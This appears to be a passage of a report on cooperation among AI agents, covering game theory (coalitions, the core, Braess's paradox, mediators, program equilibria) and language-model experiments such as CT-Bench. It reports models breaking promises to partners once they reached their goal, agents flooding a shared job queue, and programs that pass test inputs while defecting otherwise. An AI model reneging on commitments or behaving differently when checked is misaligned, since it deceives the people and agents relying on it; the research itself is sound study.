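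In the example, the risks of an attack matter more than repetition. Repetition alone does not make trade the better choice, because a captured machine also keeps producing every day. If A values proofs and translations equally, a successful takeover is worth 48 items a day, against 25.5 from the trade at three quarters of a proof. If a failed attack would cost A its own machine, A should attack only if its chance of success is above about 53%. If the attack would destroy B's machine, A has nothing to gain. Property rights help B when somebody can impose such losses on A, but help little if A is strong enough to ignore the courts.

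### Three kinds of dependence

In the example, B could manage without A. But many agents lack something they need, and what they can get depends on whether the other agent needs something in return. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called CT-Bench to compare these situations.

Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a board of 4 by 4 squares and try to reach the opposite corner. To step onto a square, a player gives up one chip of that square's colour. The start and goal are green, and the other 14 squares are half red and half blue. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue chips and 2 green ones. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing. The shortest routes take 6 moves, so a player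 that follows one using only its own chips has 10 of its 16 chips left and scores 70.

The layout of the squares determines who needs whom. Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards and calculated each player's solo baseline.

| Type of board | Number of boards | Who can reach the goal alone | Solo baselines (Red, Blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Both | (70, 70) |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Neither | (0, 0) |
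| Asymmetric | 40 | Only Red | (70, 0) |

The players could cooperate in one of two ways. In ordinary trading, they swapped chips on the spot. In Pay-for-Partner, they promised to pay for some of each other's later moves but could break the promise. Wyse and colleagues concentrated on Pay-for-Partner because it requires trust.

The experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, all from 2025. In the main experiment, each model played against a copy of itself once per board and contract type, except GPT-4.1, which played five times. The prompts instructed the models to be selfish and to cooperate only if they strictly benefited. The prompts also listed a best route for each player, so that the test would measure bargaining more than route-finding.

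In the Pay-for-Partner version without contracts, no model brought both players above their solo baselines on any asymmetric board, although such outcomes were feasible. The maximum total is 140 points on every board, which is twice the sum of the two baselines on an asymmetric board. With ordinary trading, Blue can trade two blue chips for one red chip, which gives Red 75 points and Blue 65. If Blue gave still more, Red could get as much as 120 and Blue would still score 20.

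The promises in Pay-for-Partner allow similar deals. Suppose Blue's best route crosses one red square and four blue ones, and Red takes the same route. If each pays for the other's moves on squares of its own colour, Blue covers four of Red's moves and Red covers one of Blue's. Red ends with 85 points and Blue with 55. If the route has two red squares and three blue ones, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65.

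The zero partly reflects how strict the measure is, since it requires both players to score more than their baselines. If Red and Blue each cover one move for the other, both get 70. This is a Pareto improvement on the baseline of (70, 0), but it does not count because Red gains nothing. If Red covers one of Blue's moves for nothing, Red drops to 65 and Blue rises to 75. A model can do well without meeting the requirement. With Llama 4 Maverick, both players reached the goal in 95% of games across all 80 boards and together earned 97% of the maximum total, but on the asymmetric boards Red was never paid more than it gave up.

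Other models often failed to help each other at all. When two copies of Qwen-3-30B played together, both reached the goal in only 26% of games. Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises to pay, compared with an average of 32% across the six models and 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### What contracts changed

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, and tested three kinds. In a coded chip contract, the players agree on particular squares and a program transfers the chips automatically. A player that cannot supply a chip it owes scores zero. A natural-language contract covers the same kind of deal, but the contract is the negotiation itself, and another language model consults it at every move to decide whether it applies. The third kind transfers up to 20 points from a player that reaches the goal to the other player.

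Averaged over the six models, the results were as follows. The last column covers only the asymmetric boards.

| Way of cooperating | Contract | Share of maximum total | Both reach the goal | Both above solo baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-for-Partner | None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Pay-for-Partner | Coded chip contract | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Pay-for-Partner | Natural language | 75% | 57% | 9% |
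| Pay-for-Partner | Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Ordinary trading | None | 81% | 65% | 20% |
| Ordinary trading | Coded chip contract | 84% | 71% | 17% |
| Ordinary trading | Natural language | 73% | 53% | 13% |
| Ordinary trading | Points | 82% | 66% | 26% |

Wyse and colleagues conclude that contracts can improve cooperation beyond what regular trading achieves. This holds for the total score under coded chip contracts, but the evidence for mutual gain is weaker. Both players beat their baselines twice as often when they could swap chips on the spot without a contract as they did with any of the contracts in Pay-for-Partner. Adding a points contract to ordinary trading raised that rate from 20% to 26%, but the margins of error overlap.

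On asymmetric boards, the gains from contracts went mainly to Blue, the player that needed help. With coded chip contracts in Pay-for-Partner, Blue's average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. In about half of these contracts, each player covered the same number of squares, which helps Blue but leaves Red no better off than it would have been alone. Red could have asked for more, but only by working out a new route across blue squares and terms that made it worthwhile. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed these opportunities and settled for balanced terms.

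When both players need help, a binding contract can benefit even the one that would otherwise cheat. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on the mutually dependent boards. Without a contract, when Qwen played Red and moved first, it let GPT-4.1 supply the chips for its moves, reached the goal and stopped cooperating. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a coded chip contract, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. Although the contract prevented Qwen from reneging, Qwen scored higher because the contract also gave it help that it had often failed to get without one.

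Dependence can also end partway through a game. On some mutually dependent boards, both squares next to the goal have the same colour, so one player needs the other's help just before the end. Once the player with the right chips has secured its own route, it has no selfish reason to keep its promise. Players in this position broke 30% of their promises without a contract and 21% with a points contract, which could reward them for the other player's success.

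Natural-language contracts sometimes made outcomes worse. On the mutually dependent boards in Pay-for-Partner, both players reached the goal in 46% of games with such a contract and 61% without one. Each player needed two chips from the other, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players had to cooperate further. They often declined to, reasoning that the contract already met their needs. Coded chip contracts covered about as many squares, but players who had them made twice as many further deals. In ordinary trading, natural-language contracts cut the total on these boards from 93% of the maximum to 64%.

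### How a new option can hurt everyone

The players with natural-language contracts used the additional option badly. In other games, an additional option leaves every agent worse off even though each uses it sensibly. This cannot happen to an agent acting alone, which can ignore any option it does not like. But when several agents interact, each is also affected by how the others use the option. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple case, since both agents would do better if neither could defect.

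Braess's paradox is the best-known example. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same end, through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A is narrow, and its travel time in minutes is the number of drivers on it divided by 100. The road from A to the end is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the wide road first and the narrow one second. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching.

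Suppose the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while a wide one takes 45. Every driver therefore takes the narrow road to A, the link to B and the narrow road to the end, for a total of 80 minutes. Switching to a route with a wide road would take a driver 85 minutes, so nobody switches, although everyone would save 15 minutes if nobody used the link.

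The link does enlarge the feasible set. If a traffic controller sent 500 drivers over the link and divided the rest evenly between the two old routes, the average trip would take about 64.7 minutes, which is the best feasible average and about 20 seconds shorter than before. The 500 would need only 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so the drivers would have to take turns using the link for all of them to gain. At equilibrium, however, the link makes trips 15 minutes longer.

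The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the paradox in 1968, and an English version appeared as Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In the original example, the link's effect depends on the amount of traffic. With 2 units of traffic, the link cuts the trip from 61 minutes to 52. With 6 units, it lengthens the trip from 83 minutes to 92. With 20 units, drivers ignore it and the trip takes 160 minutes either way. Testing a new option with only a few agents could therefore show a benefit that turns into a loss when more agents arrive.

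Better reasoning by each driver does not solve the problem. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (2025), which places 18 language-model agents in a repeated version of this game, points out that it is a potential game. Agents that take turns switching to their quickest route therefore eventually reach an equilibrium, which in Braess's example is the slow outcome.

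The paradox also seems to occur on real roads. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) describes it as neither rare nor anomalous under realistic assumptions, and cites observations from New York, Boston and Seoul. Evidence from road closures is harder to interpret than the model, because some people stop making the trip when a road closes, which can speed up traffic even without the paradox.

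### Crowded queues

Agents that share a computer system can also slow one another down. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, described earlier, the agents sent so many requests that in one run the system accepted only about one in 20,000. This figure shows that the agents wasted a great deal of effort, but not how much work they lost, because Anthropic does not report how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed.

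Anthropic attributes the flooding partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of a model with similar instructions and information tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their branch of the code the same name. If one such agent decides to send requests constantly, the others will probably do so too. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

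Similar agents can crowd a resource even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose ten agents each have one job, and two queues can each process five jobs an hour. If all ten reason alike and choose the same queue, only five jobs finish in the first hour, whereas all ten finish if the agents split evenly. No agent gains by switching queues after an even split, so they only need a way to agree on one. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can settle on common practices, but notes that its success would depend on their instructions, their motives and how readily the underlying model collaborates.

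Agreement is harder to maintain when agents can get ahead by sending more requests. If all the others send one request a minute, an agent that sends 30 a second will probably get its job accepted sooner. Each agent then has a reason to break a promise to hold back, and a forum alone cannot prevent that. The system's operator could instead limit how many requests each agent can send. This can help agents that don't trust one another, just as closing the link would help the 4,000 drivers.

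## What coalitions can guarantee

Some agents in a crowded queue could follow a common plan without waiting for the operator to set limits. Game theorists call any group that might do so a coalition, and the group of all agents the grand coalition. The characteristic function, v, assigns to each coalition S the total payoff v(S) that it can secure. Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, gives a standard definition of v(S) as the most that the members can guarantee when everyone else acts to minimize their total. For a single agent, this is the guaranteed payoff. For a larger coalition, one number is enough to describe what the members can secure only if they can transfer payoff to each other.

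In the game of Matching, described earlier, three agents get 1/3 each if they all act alike, and otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. The worst an agent can face is two opponents who always act alike. If it picks one of the two actions by tossing a coin, it matches them half the time and gets 1/3, and otherwise gets nothing, so it can be sure of 1/6 on average. Two agents who use a shared coin toss to pick a common action can be sure of the remaining 5/6 between them, whereas each can secure only 1/6 alone.

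A merged group can always guarantee at least as much as its parts could separately. Suppose S and T have no members in common. S has a plan that secures v(S) whatever outsiders do, and T has a plan that secures v(T). After merging, the members of S can still carry out S's plan while the members of T carry out T's. Each plan works against anything the other group might do, so the merged group is sure of both amounts:

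v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Under this property, called superadditivity, a merger enlarges the part of the agents' joint feasible set that its members can secure without anyone else's consent. It does not follow that the merger adds outcomes to the joint set itself.

### Forcing outcomes

The same reasoning works without payoffs or payments. An effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each coalition can force. A coalition can force a set if its members have a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in the set whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates this with the voting rules of the early European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. No country could force or rule out anything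 alone, but the three largest together could force any decision. Luxembourg's vote never mattered, because it could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, and their votes always added up to an even number.

*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) develops coalition logic, a formal language for statements about what groups can bring about. Under its version of superadditivity, if a coalition S can force X and a disjoint coalition T can force Y, then S and T together can force an outcome that satisfies both. For example, if one agent can keep a project's cost below 100 and another can ensure that it ends by Friday, together they can ensure both. Two disjoint coalitions therefore can never have contradictory powers, since together they could force something impossible.

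*Beyond Ability* (2026) derives from superadditivity that adding members never reduces what a coalition can force. The newcomers can always force "some outcome or other", and adding this to what the original members can force takes nothing away. A broken robot that joins a robot football team and keeps blocking the opponents' goal is not a counterexample, because the team could never guarantee a win with a robot standing there, and the broken robot cannot follow a joint strategy anyway.

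### When merging costs more than it gains

Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, find superadditivity intuitively compelling but say it can fail for several reasons, including that acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal. Airiau describes work on task allocation that limits the size of coalitions because of the overhead of negotiating with many partners. Beyond some size, a coalition brings no benefit. Experiments with teams of language-model agents, covered later, measure such overhead.

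An example from Jakob (2018), in *Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, shows how a merger can go too far:

| Coalition | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 2 |
| Agent 2 alone | 2 |
| Agent 3 alone | 4 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 5 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 7 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 8 |
| All three | 9 |

Any two agents gain by merging, but if agent 1 joins agents 2 and 3 after they have merged, the total drops from 10 to 9. The three could avoid this loss by agreeing that agent 1 will work alone. Aumann and Dreze define the superadditive cover of a game, which gives each coalition the highest total its members can reach under any division into groups. In this example, the cover gives the grand coalition of all three agents 10. A merger therefore reduces the total only if it stops the members from working as they did before.

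Shared proceeds can have that effect even when nothing physically prevents the old way of working. Aumann and Dreze suggest that two farmers who merge their farms might both work with less care. Suppose a farmer can grow a crop worth 10 by working carefully, at a personal cost of 4, or a crop worth 5 by working carelessly, at no cost. Alone, each works carefully and keeps 6. Now suppose they merge, split the proceeds equally, and divide the labour better, which makes every crop worth 10% more. Careful work then adds 5.5 to the joint proceeds, but the farmer who does it receives only half, 2.75, and still bears the cost of 4. Both become careless and get 5.5 each. They could do better by agreeing to work carefully, but only if each can check the other's work.

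### A merger that loses money

Even a merger with no internal costs can leave its members worse off if outsiders respond to it. The standard example uses a model that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Several firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The more they make in total, the lower the price. In suitable units, a total output of Q leaves a profit of 1 − Q on each unit sold. If a firm's rivals make y in total, its best output is (1 − y)/2. This leads to the following equilibria:

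| Number of firms | Output of each | Profit per unit | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If two of the three firms merge, the merged firm earns 1/9, less than the 1/8 the two earned in total before merging. The third firm's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9, and buyers pay more.

*Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980) explains the loss in two steps. If the outsider kept its output at 1/4, the merged firm would cut its own from 1/2 to 3/8 and earn 9/64, slightly more than the 1/8 its members earned before merging. But the cut raises the price, so the outsider expands to 1/3, which reduces the merged firm's profit to less than 1/8.

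The merged firm could still produce 1/2, as its parts did together, and it would earn the old 1/8 if the outsider then produced 1/4. But if the outsider produces 1/4, the merged firm would earn more by producing less than 1/2, so the old outputs are no longer an equilibrium. If the merged firm could commit to 1/2 before the outsider chose, it would earn 1/8 again in this example and avoid the loss from merging.

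Salant and colleagues prove that with identical firms, constant unit costs and linear demand, a merger lowers the merging firms' joint profit if it includes less than 80% of the firms. A merger of two firms therefore loses money whenever any others remain. With five firms, a merger of four exactly breaks even. With twelve, a merger of seven loses more than any smaller one. Only a merger of all the firms is certain to raise joint profit. When a merger loses money, the outsiders gain more than the merging firms lose.

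These results depend on the type of competition. When firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities, mergers generally benefit the firms involved, although outside firms gain even more. Savings in production costs can also make a merger worthwhile. Salant and colleagues discuss the objection that firms sophisticated enough to merge would not keep choosing their outputs as Cournot assumed. In one alternative they offer, executives decide on mergers knowing how their managers will compete afterwards, so unprofitable mergers never happen.

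This is consistent with the proof of superadditivity, which concerns guarantees. If the outsiders produced 1 unit in total, no firm could earn a profit, so any coalition that leaves a firm out can guarantee itself exactly 0, whether or not its members merge. The firms earn the profits of 1/8 and 1/9 when the outsider pursues its own profit. An agent deciding whether to join a coalition will usually care more about these equilibrium payoffs than about the guarantee.

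### Dividing the gain

A coalition can also fail because its members cannot agree on who gets what. Game theorists test a proposed division by asking whether any smaller group could make all its members better off by leaving. The core is the set of divisions of v(N), the grand coalition's total, that pass this test because they give every coalition S at least v(S) altogether.

Airiau gives an example in which agents A and B can secure 90 together, A and C can secure 80, B and C can secure 70, and all three can secure 120. The only division in the core gives A 50, B 40 and C 30, so each pair gets exactly what it could secure by leaving. If the total for all three were any lower, the core would be empty.

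Suppose that any pair can secure 1, all three together can also secure 1, and a single agent gets nothing. This game is superadditive, but its core is empty. However the three divide the 1, somebody gets at least 1/3. The other two then have at most 2/3 between them and could get 1 by leaving. If agents 1 and 2 form a pair and take half each, agent 3 can offer agent 1 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Agent 2 can then make agent 3 a better offer, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely. Jakob shows that an equal split becomes stable if a coalition faces a penalty of at least 1/3 for leaving, and that no smaller penalty is enough.

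The core is empty in Matching too. Each pair must receive at least 5/6, which leaves at most 1/6 for the third agent. The three agents would then receive at most 1/2 in total, but they have 1 to divide.

Bondareva and Shapley independently proved in the 1960s that the core is non-empty exactly when no timetable dividing the agents' time between coalitions produces more than the grand coalition. The test assumes that a coalition which operates for half the time produces half its value. If each of the three agents who can secure 1 in pairs spends half its time with each of the others, the three pairs produce 1.5 in total. This is more than the grand coalition's 1, so the core is empty. In the example with 90, 80 and 70, the same timetable produces 120, exactly what the grand coalition can secure.

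An empty core can cause agents to pass up a gain. Aumann and Dreze credit Michael Maschler with a game in which any pair can get 8 and all three agents together can get 9. If agents 1 and 2 meet without agent 3, they can quickly agree to take 4 each. Including agent 3 would add 1 to the total, but an equal split would give each agent only 3. Agents 1 and 2 could offer agent 3 just half a unit, but once agent 3 joins the negotiation, it can try to win one of them over with a better offer. The pair therefore has good reason to leave agent 3 out, and the additional unit is lost.

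Stability sometimes comes from unequal power. If a pair can secure a payoff of 1 only when it includes agent 1, the only division in the core gives agent 1 everything. More generally, Jakob states that when a coalition gets either everything or nothing, the core is non-empty exactly when some agent has a veto. No country had a veto under the European voting rules above, since any five of the six had at least 13 votes. If the six had been dividing a fixed sum of money, some majority could always have overturned the result.

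Choosing a common policy can be easier. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the six vote on how many millions to spend on a border scheme. Germany wants to spend 1 or 2 million, but the other five would accept 5 million. Spending 5 million is the only stable outcome, because no group with enough votes to replace it would prefer another amount.

### Increasing returns to size

Large coalitions are easier to hold together when each agent adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one. Games with this property are called convex. For example, suppose each pair of agents that combines its data gains 1. One agent alone gets 0, two agents get 1 and three get 3, because the third agent forms a pair with each of the other two.

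A convex game always has a stable division. One such division comes from letting the agents join one at a time and giving each the amount by which it raises the total. In the example, they get 0, 1 and 2. If any smaller group formed on its own, with its members joining in the same order, each would find the same agents or fewer already there, and so would add no more than it did to the full group. The smaller group's value is therefore at most what its members already receive, so they can't all gain by leaving. This holds for every order of joining and for the average over all orders, called the Shapley value. In the example, the Shapley value is 1 for each agent.

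Convexity is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the game with the values 90, 80, 70 and 120, agent C adds 80 to A alone but only 30 to A and B together, but a stable division still exists. Agents that share a limited resource often have diminishing returns because each newcomer leaves less for the rest, in which case a stable division may or may not exist.

Agents may also be unable to find a stable division of their joint payoff even when one exists. Thirty agents can form more than a billion coalitions, and a stable division must give each coalition at least what it could earn on its own. Airiau notes that even in superadditive games, deciding whether the core (the set of stable divisions) is empty is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases.

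### When outsiders regroup

What a coalition earns can depend on how the outsiders organize. In the Cournot example, a firm on its own earns 1/16 if the other two firms compete and 1/9 if they have merged. The characteristic function gives each coalition a single value, defined by the worst case. For a lone firm that value is 0, although the others could hold it to 0 only by giving up their own profits.

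A partition function, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, gives a coalition's value for each way the outsiders might group themselves. According to Airiau, this grouping commonly matters because coalitions may draw on a shared resource, so what one uses is unavailable to the others, or because they may have conflicting goals. For instance, a small company might survive against several small rivals but not against the same rivals once they combine.

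With a partition function, whether a division is stable depends on what agents expect the others to do after one leaves. Suppose the three Cournot firms have merged and divide their profit of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/12. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the firm that left gets 1/9, which is more than 1/12. No division is stable if the firms expect this, because each would need at least 1/9 to stay, and that adds up to 1/3, more than the 1/4 they have to share. If the other two split up instead, the firm that left gets only 1/16, less than the 1/12 it would have got by staying.

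The remaining two firms would earn 1/9 together as a merged firm and 1/8 as separate ones, so they should split up if they can undo their merger. A firm that foresees this will not leave. Two firms will not leave together either, because the best they could then do is compete separately and earn 1/8 between them, while the equal division gives them 1/6. The three-firm merger is therefore stable partly because a merger of only two firms is unprofitable.

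This additional detail requires a much larger description. For ten agents, a characteristic function has 1,023 values, while a partition function has 562,595 because it covers every coalition in every possible grouping of the agents.

Partition functions also show how mergers can reduce the total payoff even when every merger benefits those who take part. Suppose three agents get 4 each if they stay separate. If any two merge, they get 9 together and the third gets 1. If all three merge, they get 11. Two separate agents gain by merging, since 9 is more than 8. The pair and the third agent then gain by merging, since 11 is more than 10, but the total is now less than the 12 they had when all three were separate. Airiau notes that this cannot happen if mergers never harm outsiders.

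## Repetition, mediators and readable programs

Without a binding contract, a coalition's members will carry out a joint plan only if each does at least as well by following it as by abandoning it. Agents can arrange this without enlarging the feasible set, for instance by following a shared signal, playing repeatedly, delegating to a third party, or letting one another read the programs that act for them.

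### Following a shared signal

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or dares the other to.

| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 swerves | (6, 6) | (2, 7) |
| Agent 1 dares | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

The game has two equilibria in which one agent dares and the other swerves. In a third, each agent swerves with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, daring yields 7 × 2/3 = 14/3 (about 4.67) on average, and swerving yields 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, which is also 14/3. Each agent therefore gets 14/3 on average and can't gain by changing its behaviour, but the two crash one time in nine.

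A third party can improve on this by giving each agent a private recommendation. Half the time it tells both to swerve, a quarter of the time it tells agent 1 to dare and agent 2 to swerve, and a quarter of the time it tells them the reverse. If the agents obey, each gets an average payoff of 6/2 + 7/4 + 2/4 = 5.25.

The agents have no reason to disobey. An agent told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. An agent told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so it expects 14/3 whether it obeys or not. If the third party recommended mutual swerving any more often, that probability would exceed 2/3 and an agent told to swerve would dare instead. The best symmetric result is therefore an expected payoff of 5.25 for each agent.

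Game theorists call such a scheme a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The recommendations must be private, because neither agent would swerve if it knew that the other would. A public coin toss to decide which agent swerves is stable, but it yields only 4.5 each, less than independent mixing.

An average of 5.25 is feasible even without the signal, since the agents could each swerve independently about 79% of the time. But each would then gain by daring, and the signal removes that incentive. A signal cannot do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

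### Repeating the game

Suppose two agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, another follows with probability δ. Both agents use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until either agent defects, then defects in every later round.

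An agent that always cooperates expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). One that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the expected number of later rounds must be at least one. The threat of permanent defection is credible because mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so neither agent gains by abandoning the punishment alone.

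Less equal arrangements require the agents to expect more future rounds. Suppose the agents use a shared random draw so that both cooperate in 60% of rounds, and in the other 40% agent 1 defects while agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 averages 2.4 and agent 2 averages 1.2. Agent 2 still gains 1 by defecting but loses only 0.2 in each later round, so sticking to the arrangement is worthwhile only if it expects at least five more rounds, which requires δ to be at least 5/6.

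The folk theorem generalises these calculations. An agent's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best response. With two agents, this equals the guaranteed payoff. Under the theorem, if agents care enough about the future, an equilibrium of the repeated game can support any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than its minimax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, patient agents can therefore sustain any feasible payoffs that give both more than 1.

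In its standard form, the theorem also requires that agents observe what the others did. They must not know which round is the last, because otherwise both would defect in that round of the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever had happened before. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first. With three or more agents, standard versions that require credible threats also exclude cases where agents' interests coincide so closely that the others cannot punish one without punishing another.

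### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator can support cooperation in a single round. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define it as a reliable entity that agents can authorise to play for them, and that behaves in a way specified beforehand. It cannot force anyone to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each agent then has three options:

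| | Agent 2 delegates | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 delegates | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Agent 1 cooperates | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Agent 1 defects | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent also delegates, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Unlike the source of signals in Chicken, the mediator acts for the agents who delegate, so it can act differently for one agent if the other doesn't delegate.

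Many of the divisions in the previous section were unstable because groups could leave together. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that in a rich class of settings, a mediator can support outcomes from which no coalition gains by deviating. The agents still need a suitable mediator. When Tewolde and colleagues asked language models to design one, delegating to it was an equilibrium in 80–89% of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game.

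### Programs that read one another

Agents can also cooperate without a third party if each submits a program that reads the other's code before acting. The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. An agent that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described such programs in the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no agent gains by replacing its own.

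Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for a single round, in which programs can support any payoffs that the agents can produce by randomising separately, as long as each agent gets at least its minimax payoff. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this theorem. In 2010 Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a similar result for conditional commitments between two players, who can also play without committing.

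CliqueBot is a fragile basis for cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a single comment in one copy would make the two copies defect against each other. Programs that two groups wrote independently for the same purpose would also defect against each other.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes programs that respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

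Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot's proof system can prove from its code that if P is provable, then P is true, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that a proof system of this kind that can prove this conditional can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. The result also holds if the programs are written in different languages, and for some pairs that use different proof systems.

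FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

Proofs are hard to find when the opponent is a large neural network. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of searching for a proof. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability 1, after nine simulations on average if ε is 0.1. The last simulated program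 cooperates and each one before it copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

An opponent that always defects meets cooperation only with probability ε, so its average payoff is 1 + 2ε. If ε is below one half, this is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The calculation closely resembles the one for grim trigger, with the chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, replacing the chance of another round. Cooper and colleagues describe the program as simulating a repeated game.

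Simulation becomes harder with three agents. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which agents 2 and 3 can each either give everybody 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Agent 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If all cooperate, each gets 6. If agent 2 keeps the 8, it gets 11. Agent 3 can reduce this to 8 by also refusing to give, and agent 1 can reduce it further to 5 by taking 3. Only the two punishments together deter agent 2, so agent 1 must know whom to penalise. If it simulates just one of the others and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether that agent defected first or was punishing the other. If it simulates both, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the process may never end.

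Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many levels of simulation they run. The programs can then sustain every feasible outcome that gives each agent more than its minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, although they can sustain full cooperation in this example.

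### How much the programs need to see

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies which outcomes arise when agents choose from a fixed set of eight programs. One is DupocBot, a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1.

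The equilibria fall into three groups. In one, the agents always cooperate and get 2 each. In another, they choose randomly among three programs, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5. In the third, both always defect. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each agent chooses it with probability at least 1/9 in all of these equilibria.

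To see which outcome might emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every randomly started population reached full cooperation in one set of simulations, and 97.5% did in another that used ten programs. These results depend on which programs the researchers included. Also, unlike two agents who meet only once, an evolving population has many chances to correct a bad start.

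Actual agents rarely see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that seeing part of it may not help. If each agent can always change what its program does without changing what the other sees, and the agents choose their programs without randomizing, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In their example, an agent sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, so the program can pass the tests and defect whenever the real situation looks different. In their simulations, more transparency generally led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where the programs could see very little.

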